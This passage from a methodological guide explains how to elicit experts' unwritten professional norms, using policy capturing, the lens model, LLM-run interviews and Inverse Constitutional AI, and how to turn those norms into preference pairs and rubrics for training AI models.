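Five cases prove very little, though. She may also remember the skis' owners as candid because she paid them. A grid is useful for suggesting which features matter to an expert, but testing whether they do requires cases in which the researcher controls them.

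### Policy capturing

A vignette is a short constructed case written so that chosen features vary under control. In policy capturing, an expert judges many vignettes and the researcher estimates statistically how much weight she gives each feature. The usual equation is:

J = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + error

J is her judgment, each x is a feature of the case, and each b is the weight of that feature. The constant b0 is her predicted judgment when every x is zero, and the error is the part of her judgment that the features do not explain. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

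In an invented example, an adjuster reads 16 claims for items above the 300-dollar threshold. The claims cover every combination of four yes-or-no features. She rates from 0 to 100 how likely she would be to pay each claim without a receipt, then divides 100 points among the features according to how much she thinks each one influenced her. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose her ratings contain no random variation.

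| Feature | Stated weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every household owns one | 25 | 40 |
| The inspector saw it | 55 | 20 |
| The family volunteered a fact that lowered the claim | 20 | 30 |
| The family has a lawyer | 0 | 10 |

Because the 16 claims balance the features, each estimated weight is the average rating of the eight claims with that feature minus the average of the eight without it. The adjuster believes she relies mainly on the inspector, but the kind of item counts twice as much in her ratings. She also gives families with lawyers ten extra points, though she denied doing so.

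With b0 = 10, this equation explains 88% of the variation in her ratings, and a developer might be tempted to stop there. But it is wrong by 10 points on every claim, and the errors have a pattern. Her average ratings show why:

| Type of item | Inspector did not see it | Inspector saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Few households own one | 20 | 60 |
| Nearly every household owns one | 80 | 80 |

The inspector's visit adds 40 points for a watch and nothing for a refrigerator. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Adding a term for it makes the equation exact:

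J = 60 × household + 40 × inspector − 40 × household × inspector + 30 × candid + 10 × lawyer

The interaction reveals the unwritten norm that nobody needs to have seen an item if any family would own it. The archive of burst-pipe claims could not show whether she followed a household policy or an inspection policy. These ratings suggest that neither is quite right, because either reason is usually enough for her.

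The weight for the lawyer may reflect only a practice. To get closer to a norm with policy capturing, the developer could have adjusters read the same claims with a colleague's decision attached and rate how much less they would think of that colleague. If a feature affects how much adjusters pay on claims but not their opinion of colleagues, it probably reflects a practice rather than a norm.

Experts' judgments can show interactions between factors. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two young stockbrokers rate 128 hypothetical companies on 11 factors. Interactions explained only 7% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 5% in the other's. But when Slovic measured how far each effect moved the average rating, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. For example, a high dividend counted in a stock's favor when profit margins were falling and against it when they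 were rising. When Slovic showed the first broker a graph of this and asked why, he replied that a good growing company usually keeps its money to invest, so a large dividend suggests the company has run out of ideas.

Eleven factors form 55 pairs, so about three interactions would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Slovic found five significant interactions for each broker. The two that appeared in almost identical form for both brokers are more convincing than the rest. The broker's fluent explanation is weak evidence, since people can also explain patterns that don't exist.

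### How many vignettes, and which ones

Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so Slovic's 11 factors would have required 2,048 companies. He used a carefully chosen sixteenth of them, which is enough to estimate the effects of single factors and pairs of factors if more complicated interactions are negligible. Even so, the first broker spent ten and a half hours on the task.

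The number of judgments a developer needs depends mostly on how much an expert's answers vary when she sees the same case again. If n vignettes balance the features and her repeated ratings have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is 2s/√n for a weight and 4s/√n for an interaction. If s is 15 points, the standard error for the lawyer is 7.5 with 16 vignettes, so a weight of 10 could easily be due to chance. With 64 vignettes it falls to 3.75, and the same weight would be fairly convincing. The standard error of the interaction is 15 with 16 vignettes, so its value of −40 would stand out, but detecting an interaction half as large equally well would take 64 vignettes.

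Experts tire when they have to judge too many cases. In *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of clinicians and found a median of 25 vignettes, with six or seven features each. They advise using at most six to eight features. They also mention a suggested maximum of 20 vignettes, but say there is little rigorous evidence for any limit. According to the evidence they cite, longer tasks make answers less reliable but don't bias the average.

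A developer can get around the limit by giving ten adjusters 16 vignettes each and estimating the group's weights. The analysis must then account for the similarity among one person's ratings, or it will overstate the certainty of the result. Twenty of the 30 studies that Bachmann and colleagues reviewed did not do this. Pooling also averages out real differences between adjusters, so all of them should see a few of the same vignettes.

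If two features always coincide, as in the burst-pipe archive, the developer cannot estimate their separate weights. Weaker correlations make the estimates less precise. A correlation of r between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 the factor is about 5.3, so the developer needs more than five times as many vignettes for the same precision. Different statistical measures of importance also give different results when features are correlated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the plain regression weight, which did not change significantly when 14 people judged cases under three patterns of correlation.

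Making every feature independent also produces odd cases. A vignette might describe a patient with a normal pulse, normal blood pressure and catastrophic bleeding. A nurse who doesn't find this patient believable may not judge him as she would a real one. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as they occur in life, with their natural correlations. A reasonable compromise is to delete impossible combinations, ask a practitioner whether the remaining cases are believable, and check that no two features are strongly correlated.

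### The lens model

Brunswik also developed the standard way to compare a person's judgments with the facts. In his lens model, a person judges something through cues, as if through a lens. His student Kenneth Hammond turned the model into a framework for studying how people such as clinicians use information (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

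Suppose a nurse predicts how ill each of 100 patients will become. The researcher fits one equation that predicts her judgments from the cues and another that predicts the patients' actual outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation connects the two:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if she weighs the cues in the way that they actually relate to the outcomes, so it measures her knowledge.
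- R_s is consistency, or how well the first equation fits her judgments.
- R_e is the predictability of the task, or how well the second equation fits the outcomes.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is above zero if she responds to something real that the equations omit.

If G is 0.9, R_s is 0.8, R_e is 0.7 and C is zero, her achievement is 0.50. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.63. Adding perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.70, the limit set by how well the cues predict the outcomes. A supervisor who saw only the 0.50 might send her on a course about warning signs, even though she already knows nearly everything that can be learned from the cues.

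Professional norms have no outcome to predict, but a colleague's judgments can serve as one. Suppose two adjusters' ratings correlate at only 0.5 and C is zero. If their consistencies (R_s) are 0.70 and 0.75, G is 0.95, so they share a norm but apply it unevenly. If both consistencies are 0.95, G is only 0.55, so they are following different norms. But a low R_s can also mean that an adjuster uses features or interactions missing from the equation, so the developer should repeat some vignettes to see how much her ratings of the same case vary.

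*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results from 259 task settings. People's judgments correlated with the truth at 0.55 on average, while equations fitted to their judgments would have reached 0.64. An equation adds no information to what the person already has, but it applies her weights the same way every time. On average, this consistency improved accuracy more than losing the subtleties of her judgment reduced it. Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of her judgments "bootstrapping".

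The advantage may be smaller in practice. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a real test requires new cases, and most of their settings were laboratory tasks, many with only two or three cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other artifacts. The advantage was also smaller when judges had more expertise and when they had to find the cues themselves.

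The result gives developers a good reason to train on an expert's general pattern instead of copying each of her decisions, including her lapses. But a simple equation treats every departure from the pattern as a lapse. The adjuster's disregard for whether anyone saw the refrigerator would count as an error until somebody added the interaction to the equation.

### How well professionals know their own weights

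Studies have found that doctors misjudge their own weights, as the invented adjuster did. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues asked family doctors around Plymouth, England, how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. Each case had 13 almost uncorrelated features. The doctors then rated how much each feature had influenced them.

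| Feature | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34 doctors) | Judgments showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors had usually ignored the features they said they had ignored, but had not always used the ones they said they had used. Some of the gap may be statistical, since a small but real weight can miss the threshold for significance. Still, in a study of a different illness by Kirwan and colleagues, the weights that people stated predicted their judgments worse than equal weights did for 49 of 89 people. Harries (1995), who mentions this result in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found in her own studies that about four of the 12 or 13 features influenced the average doctor.

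The Plymouth study also uncovered a disagreement about norms. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but 11 of the 33 doctors were less likely to prescribe to smokers and only three were more likely to. Some thought the drug was pointless while the patient smoked, and some withheld it to make him stop. Others asked, in effect, why they should help someone who wouldn't help himself. Doctors who were less likely to prescribe to smokers also tended to be less likely to prescribe to overweight patients. A model trained on these doctors' average would be slightly reluctant to treat smokers, a policy few of them held.

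Slovic's results for two stockbrokers are more encouraging. The first broker had helped to choose the 11 factors and could justify each one at length, but only six had a significant effect on his ratings. Even so, the weights he stated were very close to those Slovic calculated from how far each factor moved his ratings. The second broker's stated weights were less accurate. By another common measure of importance, based on variance, both brokers seemed to know themselves poorly. Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge therefore depends on which statistic is used.

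People can also recognize their own weights even when they state them badly. About ten months after the judgments, Harries showed each doctor bar charts of 12 policies, including the doctor's own, and allowed three guesses at which it was. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. For the cholesterol drug, 17 of 30 doctors found their own policy, and for migraine drugs 12 of 30 did.

Harries doubts that the doctors knew their policies all along and merely couldn't put numbers on them. Doctors who recognized their policies had not stated their weights significantly more accurately than the others, and one unusual bar may be enough to identify a chart. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) adds that they were no better at recognizing the weights they had stated. In a second experiment, doctors had to select each piece of information before they could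 see it. Their stated weights resembled what they chose to look at more than what affected their decisions.

A doctor who says that family history counts may be truthfully reporting that she always checks it. Checking it may well be a norm, since colleagues would think badly of a doctor who never asked. So a developer should keep the weights that practitioners state as evidence of what a competent practitioner looks at, and use the weights estimated from their judgments as evidence of what changes their minds.

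The developer should also show each expert her estimated weights and ask whether she would defend them. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that this kind of feedback has helped people resolve disagreements. They also say that it teaches complex tasks much better than telling people how their cases turned out, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that either kind of feedback improved performance. For eliciting norms, the expert's reaction matters more than accuracy. For example, if an adjuster sees ten points for a lawyer and says "that shouldn't be there," the developer learns which norm she thinks she broke.

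### From ratings to preference pairs

Experts can also choose between vignettes instead of rating them. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis and use it to learn, for example, how much extra people will pay for a quieter washing machine. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) treats conjoint analysis and policy capturing as a single method. Bachmann and colleagues prefer choices because ratings and rankings assume too much about people's mental abilities.

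Preference data for training AI models work on the same principle. A reward model is fitted to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate what they value, although it uses whole texts instead of a few named features. The important difference is how people assemble the pairs.

In preference data, the two responses usually answer the same request, so one pair cannot show whether the patient's grey skin affected the choice. Suppose 80% of nurses prefer "call the surgeon now" to "check again in an hour" when the patient's skin is grey. They might prefer it for any patient. The developer needs a second pair with the same two responses for the same patient with normal skin. If only 30% now prefer the call, grey skin increases the call's lead in score by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. Ordinary preference data seldom contain the matching request, because collectors want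 as many different requests as possible.

The responses also differ in many ways at once. Suppose the answer that recommends a call is also the longer one in 950 of 1,000 pairs. Nurses' choices in those 950 pairs reflect their preferences for calls and for length combined, and only the other 50 can separate the two. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would help slowly, while writing 200 pairs in which both answers are the same length would quickly show whether nurses prefer the call itself.

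The advantage of ordinary pairs is that they can contain differences a designer would never have thought to vary, because nobody chose their features in advance. A developer can look through them for surprising choices and then write controlled pairs to find out what caused those choices.

### Cues that the author leaves out

The author of a vignette can include only the cues they know about. If a developer describes surgical patients only by age, warning score and days since the operation, no analysis of the nurses' ratings will show that nurses also look at skin color. The equation may still fit the ratings well, because the nurses can use only the information in the vignette. Of the 30 studies that Bachmann and colleagues reviewed, 12 took their features from published literature, where unwritten norms are unlikely to appear.

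Results from the lens model suggest that experts do use such cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find the cues themselves. Part of this could come from experts combining the known cues in complicated ways, but Karelaia and Hogarth also suspect that judges had information the investigators did not know about.

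Experts may imagine details that a constructed case leaves out. Slovic's brokers said they pictured real companies while reading about invented ones. A nurse who reads "score of 2, quiet" may picture a man with a grey face, while her colleague pictures a man asleep. Their ratings will then differ even though they share the same norm. After each vignette, the developer should ask what the nurse imagined and what else she would have wanted to know.

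Rating a written description of a cue also doesn't show whether the nurse would have noticed the cue herself. If the case includes the sentence "his skin is a little grey," her rating shows only what she thinks grey skin calls for. Photographs or video would require her to notice more on her own, if patients agree to their use.

The best sources of features are therefore the earlier interviews and observation, along with repertory grids. The best check is a set of real cases that the developer did not use to write the vignettes. If the equation predicts a nurse's ratings of constructed patients but not her decisions about real ones, she is probably responding to something on the ward that the vignettes omit.

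## Using language models to question experts or put their norms into words

Policy capturing depends on interviews, and it produces weights that somebody still has to put into words. Developers can use language models for both jobs. A model can interview experts about their work, or it can read their decisions in many cases and write down the norm that seems to explain them. An interview may fail because its questions never cover the decisions that matter, and a norm inferred from decisions may fit them without being what the experts had in mind.

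### How a model conducts an interview

An interviewer model is usually an ordinary chat model that follows a long set of instructions, called a system prompt. Anthropic (2025) used one to interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. The researchers put their goals, hypotheses and interviewing advice in the prompt. The model drafted a plan of questions, which the researchers edited. It then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting its questions to the answers. A researcher then analyzed the transcripts with the model's help, and another AI tool grouped them by theme. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports a later round of interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries.

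A team of human interviewers could not easily do that, but 15 minutes is too short for a full account of even one difficult case. A microbiologist told Anthropic's model about a bacterial strain that needed a new step whenever the cells reached a particular color. The differences in color "have to be seen to be understood", the microbiologist said, and people seldom write them down. The interview showed that this knowledge exists but did not establish what the colors look like.

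For the surgical ward, the prompt would have to specify much more. It could set out the steps of the Critical Decision Method and forbid the model to name a sign the nurse has not mentioned. Without that rule, the model may well suggest signs to her that it learned from nursing textbooks. Models also tend to ask poor questions when they have no plan. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), which is about finding out what people need from software, cites tests in which freely chatting models began with generic questions and struggled to uncover needs people had left implicit.

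Follow-up questions matter a lot because experts' first answers are usually general. Suppose an insurance adjuster types that you get a feel for when a claimant's list of belongings is padded. She will probably give another general answer if the model asks what signs she looks for, but she has to remember a particular claim if it asks which item on the last padded list made her suspicious.

Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could write good follow-up questions for interviews. Trained interviewers had asked people how they choose an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. The researchers cut the transcripts off before a follow-up question and had GPT-4o write the next one. Raters found its questions about as relevant, clear and informative as the interviewers' own. In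 another experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote a question meant to avoid a mistake the interviewer had made, such as failing to draw out tacit knowledge or accepting an unclear answer. Raters thought GPT-4o avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs, which is a good reason to list common mistakes in the prompt.

However, the raters were members of the public reading single questions, and nobody put the questions to the original interviewees. The test also required little memory, because all but two of the interviewers' 146 follow-ups depended on no more than the last four turns of the conversation. Someone interviewing the nurse may need to return to a remark about the patient's lunch made half an hour earlier.

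In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 13 of 66 respondents complained of repetitive questions and 9 of superficiality. The system in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) is meant to prevent both problems. It estimates how much an employee knows as the interview goes on, adapts its questions to that level and checks that each question differs from the earlier ones.

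The model's summary needs as much care as its questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* warns that summaries may omit, reorganize or alter details, and a test in psychiatry suggests that models also fill gaps. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and a language model questioned simulated patients and completed a form about them. The clinicians left 50% of the fields unclear or unaddressed, compared with 22% for the model. The model may have asked more, but the researchers attribute the difference to clinicians declining to judge when a patient had given no clear information, while the model was more likely to commit to an answer. A model summarizing an interview with a nurse could likewise fill gaps with what textbooks recommend, and a reader would not be able to tell.

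A developer should therefore have the model attach the nurse's exact words to every statement in the summary and mark everything else as unknown. The nurse should then correct the summary. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a similar check, in which experienced energy workers would approve each item before a system stored it, but the system is still only a design.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

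*Can AI interview?* (2026) compared chat interviews led by a model with those led by trained people. The answers were equally on topic and similarly specific, and the model collected more material per minute. In a pilot for *AInterviewer* (2026), people gave human interviewers 38% longer answers to each question, though the paper does not consider the difference statistically significant. The model-led interviews still produced more text in total. A model apparently gets more text by asking more questions, which is useful for surveying opinions but less so for reconstructing one difficult case.

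People may also talk about different things with a model than with a human interviewer. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared human-led and model-led research interviews about AI. People explained their distrust of AI to human interviewers by recalling particular bad experiences, while the model-led interviews contained more talk about the future. The comparison was qualitative, and something other than the type of interviewer may explain the difference. If the difference is real, it is a problem for anyone using models to collect accounts of particular incidents.

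None of these studies tested whether a model can elicit a profession's unwritten norms. Anthropic did interview professionals, but about AI rather than how colleagues judge one another's work. A direct test would have a model and a trained person each interview similar groups of nurses about difficult patients. Other nurses on the ward could then say which norms they recognized, without knowing who had done each interview.

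### What an hour of general questions misses

The best test of a model-run interview is whether it helps predict the person's decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. The model asked ten questions on themes such as fears, coping with stress and conflicts of values, followed by three to five questions based on the person's answers, and then wrote a summary. The participants also answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's answers to the dilemmas from different parts of the interview.

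| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers only | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 0.388 |

These differences are all small enough to be due to chance. Tailoring the follow-up questions to the person did not help either. For the 26 people who also answered a fixed set, the scores were 0.402 with tailored questions and 0.394 with fixed ones.

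To find out why, Su and colleagues had a model from another company examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options, so a better predictor would have had little evidence to use. The auditing model also read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and question it checked, but the person had explicitly discussed that kind of situation in only nine. When there was evidence, the option the evidence favored matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time. No human checked these audits, although a second model from a different company largely agreed with them.

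In the transcripts, people described what they were like. With the tailored follow-ups included, GPT-5 guessed a person's Myers-Briggs personality type within two tries 54% of the time, up from 33% without them. But people seldom said what they would do when two particular obligations conflicted.

This is good evidence against asking nurses about their general approach to care and expecting a model to work out when they would call a surgeon. It does not count against asking about a grey patient with a score of 2, because that is the same kind of decision the model will later have to make. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the target decisions. Asking for real incidents is not enough by itself. Their fixed follow-up questions asked for such incidents, for example a time when the person broke one of their own rules, but did not improve the predictions. Those incidents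 had no particular connection to the 25 dilemmas. Interviews about closely matched cases should do better, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

Su and colleagues also studied participants as private individuals, not as members of a profession. People rarely have to defend their personal values to colleagues, and the participants' answers were not very stable. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same position on both in only 33% of cases. Even a perfect account of someone's principles might therefore have predicted their answers poorly. Nurses' decisions about calling a surgeon may be steadier because nurses correct one another. The study used the most common answer only as a baseline, but a developer looking for a shared norm wants to find something close to that answer.

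### Writing guidance from experts' replies

A developer can give a model experts' decisions and ask it for the reasoning behind them, instead of asking the experts to explain. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues tested this on real conversations with first- to fifth-grade pupils. Each example ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one from the novice tutor in the conversation and one that an expert wrote later. The framework it was compared with came from interviews with four experts and had three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

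Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges and asked it to extract how the experts think. In one of the resulting guides, which had eight steps, tutors first acknowledge the pupil's effort, then ask questions that lead the pupil to the mistake, and finish with encouragement. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote some guides without any examples and others that used the examples but were limited to three steps.

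In one experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes, and also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the other, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics saw one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared each score with that of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

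| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, no examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from examples | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from examples, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guide derived from examples scored 0.246 points higher than the interview framework when GPT-4o wrote the replies and 0.517 points higher when novices wrote them. Limiting the guide to three steps lowered scores by 0.093 points for GPT-4o and 0.552 for novices. This is a reason for developers to let the model choose the form in which it states a norm.

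The improvement was mainly in tone. Novices' replies scored 0.818 points higher for caring with the guide from examples than with the interview framework, but the difference in usefulness could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4o's own replies gained 0.448 points for caring and 0.170 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness is doubtful. The interview framework mentions encouragement as one of about ten strategies, whereas the guide from examples makes praising the pupil's effort a separate early step. About 60% of the replies from novices using that guide began with something like "Good try".

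The four experts may have encouraged pupils routinely without thinking it worth much emphasis. But Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a college web page of general tips on correcting students, and its replies scored about as well overall as with the guide from examples, and higher for caring. This standard was therefore already written down on a public web page. Replies based on the guide from examples scored 0.404 points higher for usefulness than those based on the tips, so the guide probably contained something specific to teaching mathematics.

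The title of Cho and colleagues' paper claims that language models can explain experts better than experts themselves. The scores are a weak basis for this general claim, because a model did most of the scoring. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o also scored the replies it wrote using the guide from examples 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies. If the aim is to describe what experts do, a score well above theirs suggests that the guide may reflect the scorer's biases instead. The main results held up with models from other companies, though those models may share some of GPT-4o's biases. An older and weaker model failed the test, and its guides did worse than the interview framework.

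The comparison is also unfair to interviews in some ways. It included only one interview framework, which reads more like a scheme for labeling replies than like advice to a beginner, so novices may have found it hard to use however much the experts had revealed. The ordinary records contained only the novices' replies, so somebody had to ask experts how they would have answered the same pupils before the model could compare them. A developer could do the same on the surgical ward by having experienced and newly qualified nurses respond to the same described patients, then asking a model how the two sets of responses differ.

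### Compressing choices into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced a way to turn preference data into a short list of principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, the use of a written constitution to train a model. The inverse method has five steps:

1. A model reads each pair of responses, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
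2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that mislead or seldom apply, and ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

Researchers can check the list by giving a model only the principles and having it predict people's choices on new pairs. Many models already share common preferences, so they could do well without using the list. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in one dataset. The model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles inferred from 65 pairs. On the original choices, the principles made little difference because the model already agreed with most of those choices. A developer should always test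 the model without the list too. If a model agrees with 80% of nurses' choices both with and without a list, the test does not show whether the list is correct.

The ranking can also hide a norm. Suppose nurses make 200 choices between responses. The principle "prefer calling the surgeon if the patient has changed since morning" applies to 80 pairs and is right in 68, so its score is 68 − 12 = 56. The principle "prefer the longer response" applies to 190 pairs and is right in 133, so its score is 133 − 57 = 76. The length principle ranks higher, even though it is right in only 70% of the pairs it applies to, compared with 85% for the surgeon principle. By default, the program also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, which would remove a norm for a rare situation. The developer should read the low-ranked and discarded principles too.

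Response length is a plausible alternative explanation for the choices. In two large public datasets, Findeis and colleagues found that about 57% of the relevant choices went to responses that a model considered overly long. They also acknowledge that a principle may predict choices even if nobody used it, and that different lists of principles may predict the same choices equally well, as with the two policies that fit every burst-pipe claim.

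A list of principles leaves open what to do when they conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same lists in two ways: either a judge model read the whole list and chose a response, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures chose the same response only 73% of the time. Models also interpreted principles differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favored about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model repeated the task. A norm that a developer has checked with one model may therefore be interpreted differently by another.

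Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and having a model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the judge model and the majority vote rose to 78%, but the accuracy of the judge model's predictions rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, where guessing would get 50%. These datasets contain general chatbot requests and choices by members of the public, who want different things. Nurses' choices between responses about patients might be easier to predict. Researchers have also tried finding principles with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break text into recurring features, and having simulated personas debate them.

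### Asking experts to break the wording

Rewriting a principle after seeing its failures should work better if practitioners supply the failures, because they know of situations that are not in the data. It is also better to ask them for counterexamples than for approval, since people can easily accept a fluent sentence that sounds like their profession. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect experts' decisions on a set of cases before anyone discusses a norm, with decisions by novices on the same cases if possible. Set a third of the cases aside.
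2. Give a model the other cases and ask for at least two different norms that fit the experts' decisions, along with the cases that each norm fails to explain.
3. Show the norms to several experts separately. Ask each for a case in which a respected colleague would depart from the norm, and a case in which somebody could follow it to the letter and still lose colleagues' respect.
4. Have the model revise the wording, and apply the new version to all the earlier cases to make sure it still fits. An expert then corrects or accepts it.
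5. When experts run out of counterexamples, test the norm on the cases set aside. Have two models from different companies and a few practitioners who took no part apply it, and compare the models' answers with those they give without the norm.

For the paralegal's norm about doubtful witnesses, the drafts might develop like this:

| Draft | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| If you doubt a witness, tell the lawyer in person and keep it out of the memo. | The witness says he saw the traffic light from a bus stop, but a photograph shows a wall in the way. Colleagues would expect to find this in the memo. |
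| Put conflicting facts in the memo. Give your impression of the witness's honesty in person. | The lawyer is away and must decide tonight whether to rely on the witness. Colleagues would expect a phone call. |
| Put conflicting facts in the memo. Tell the lawyer your impression of the witness's honesty, by phone if necessary, before she has to rely on him. | None yet |

The photograph forces the experts to separate a fact that the lawyer can check from the paralegal's impression of a person.

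If experts disagree about whether a case breaks the norm, the developer should record both opinions rather than let the model write a compromise that neither side holds. Even if the norm's wording gives the experts' answer on all 30 cases set aside for testing, it could still fail on up to about one in ten similar cases, at 95% confidence.

Some norms will gain another exception with every revision. The experts may be responding to something that the wording cannot convey, as with the neonatal nurses' "look of the baby". At that point the developer should stop rewriting the norm and keep the cases and the experts' decisions, which can train a model without a finished statement of the norm.

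## Turning elicited norms into comparisons, rubrics and demonstrations

Once experts have explained a norm or shown it in their decisions, somebody has to turn it into records that a developer can train a model on. Each of the usual formats leaves something out. A comparison records the expert's verdict but not her reason. A rubric includes the reasons but combines them in the same way whatever the circumstances. A demonstration shows good conduct but not when the same conduct would be wrong. A written principle covers many cases, but a person or a model has to interpret it in each one. Using several formats for the same norm recovers some of what each leaves out, as an invented interview with the paralegal illustrates.

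### From a transcript to a pair of responses

A client who was hurt in a road accident phones the law firm at ten in the morning. In two days she has a deposition, at which the other side's lawyer will question her under oath. She hasn't slept, and she asks the paralegal whether they are going to win. The paralegal later describes the call to an interviewer:

> "I told her that's one for Ms. Chen, I can't answer it. But you don't leave it there. She'd been up all night. So first I said I was sorry, and that lots of people feel like that before a deposition, and then I said Ms. Chen would call her today. If we wait until tomorrow, she'll have decided we're hiding something. We had a temp who'd just say, 'I'm not permitted to give legal advice.' That's true, but people hung up feeling they'd done something wrong. The only time I don't promise a call is when Ms. Chen's in trial, because then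 it won't happen, and that's worse."

The written rule here is that American states forbid people without a law license to give legal advice, with limited exceptions. Firms generally treat a prediction about a client's own case as advice. The temp obeyed this rule, so the paralegal must disapprove of him for another reason. The unwritten norms in her story are to acknowledge a client's fear before declining to answer and to get the lawyer to call the client the same day.

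Both responses in a comparison should obey the written rule. If one of them predicted a win, paralegals would reject it for that reason, and their choice would reveal nothing about the phone call. The responses should also differ in only one norm. This pair tests the norm about the call:

- **Response A:** "I'm sorry you've had such a bad night. A lot of people feel like this before a deposition. Whether you'll win is a question for Ms. Chen, and I can't answer it for her. I'll ask her to call you today, before she leaves the office."
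- **Response B:** "I'm sorry you've had such a bad night. A lot of people feel like this before a deposition. Whether you'll win is a question for Ms. Chen, and I can't answer it for her. I'll ask her to call you soon, once she has some time."

The two responses are equally long and kind. In a second pair, both responses would promise a call today but differ in tone, and one would include the temp's sentence. The developer should show both pairs to paralegals who have not read the interview, since one person's story doesn't establish a norm.

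Response A can also serve as a demonstration. If the model will take actions as well as write replies, the demonstration should include the message it sends to Ms. Chen. The norm is that the lawyer calls, and a model trained only on the reply may learn to promise a call without arranging one.

### Scoring the responses with a rubric

*Autorubric*, an open-source tool that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe, uses the common formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

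score = (w1v1 + w2v2 + ...) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), held between 0 and 1

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each v is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a response that meets it loses points. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores exactly 1.

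| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the client's worry before declining to answer | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says that the question is one for the lawyer | 3 | Met | Met |
| Promises to ask the lawyer to call today | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Predicts whether the client will win | −8 | Not met | Not met |
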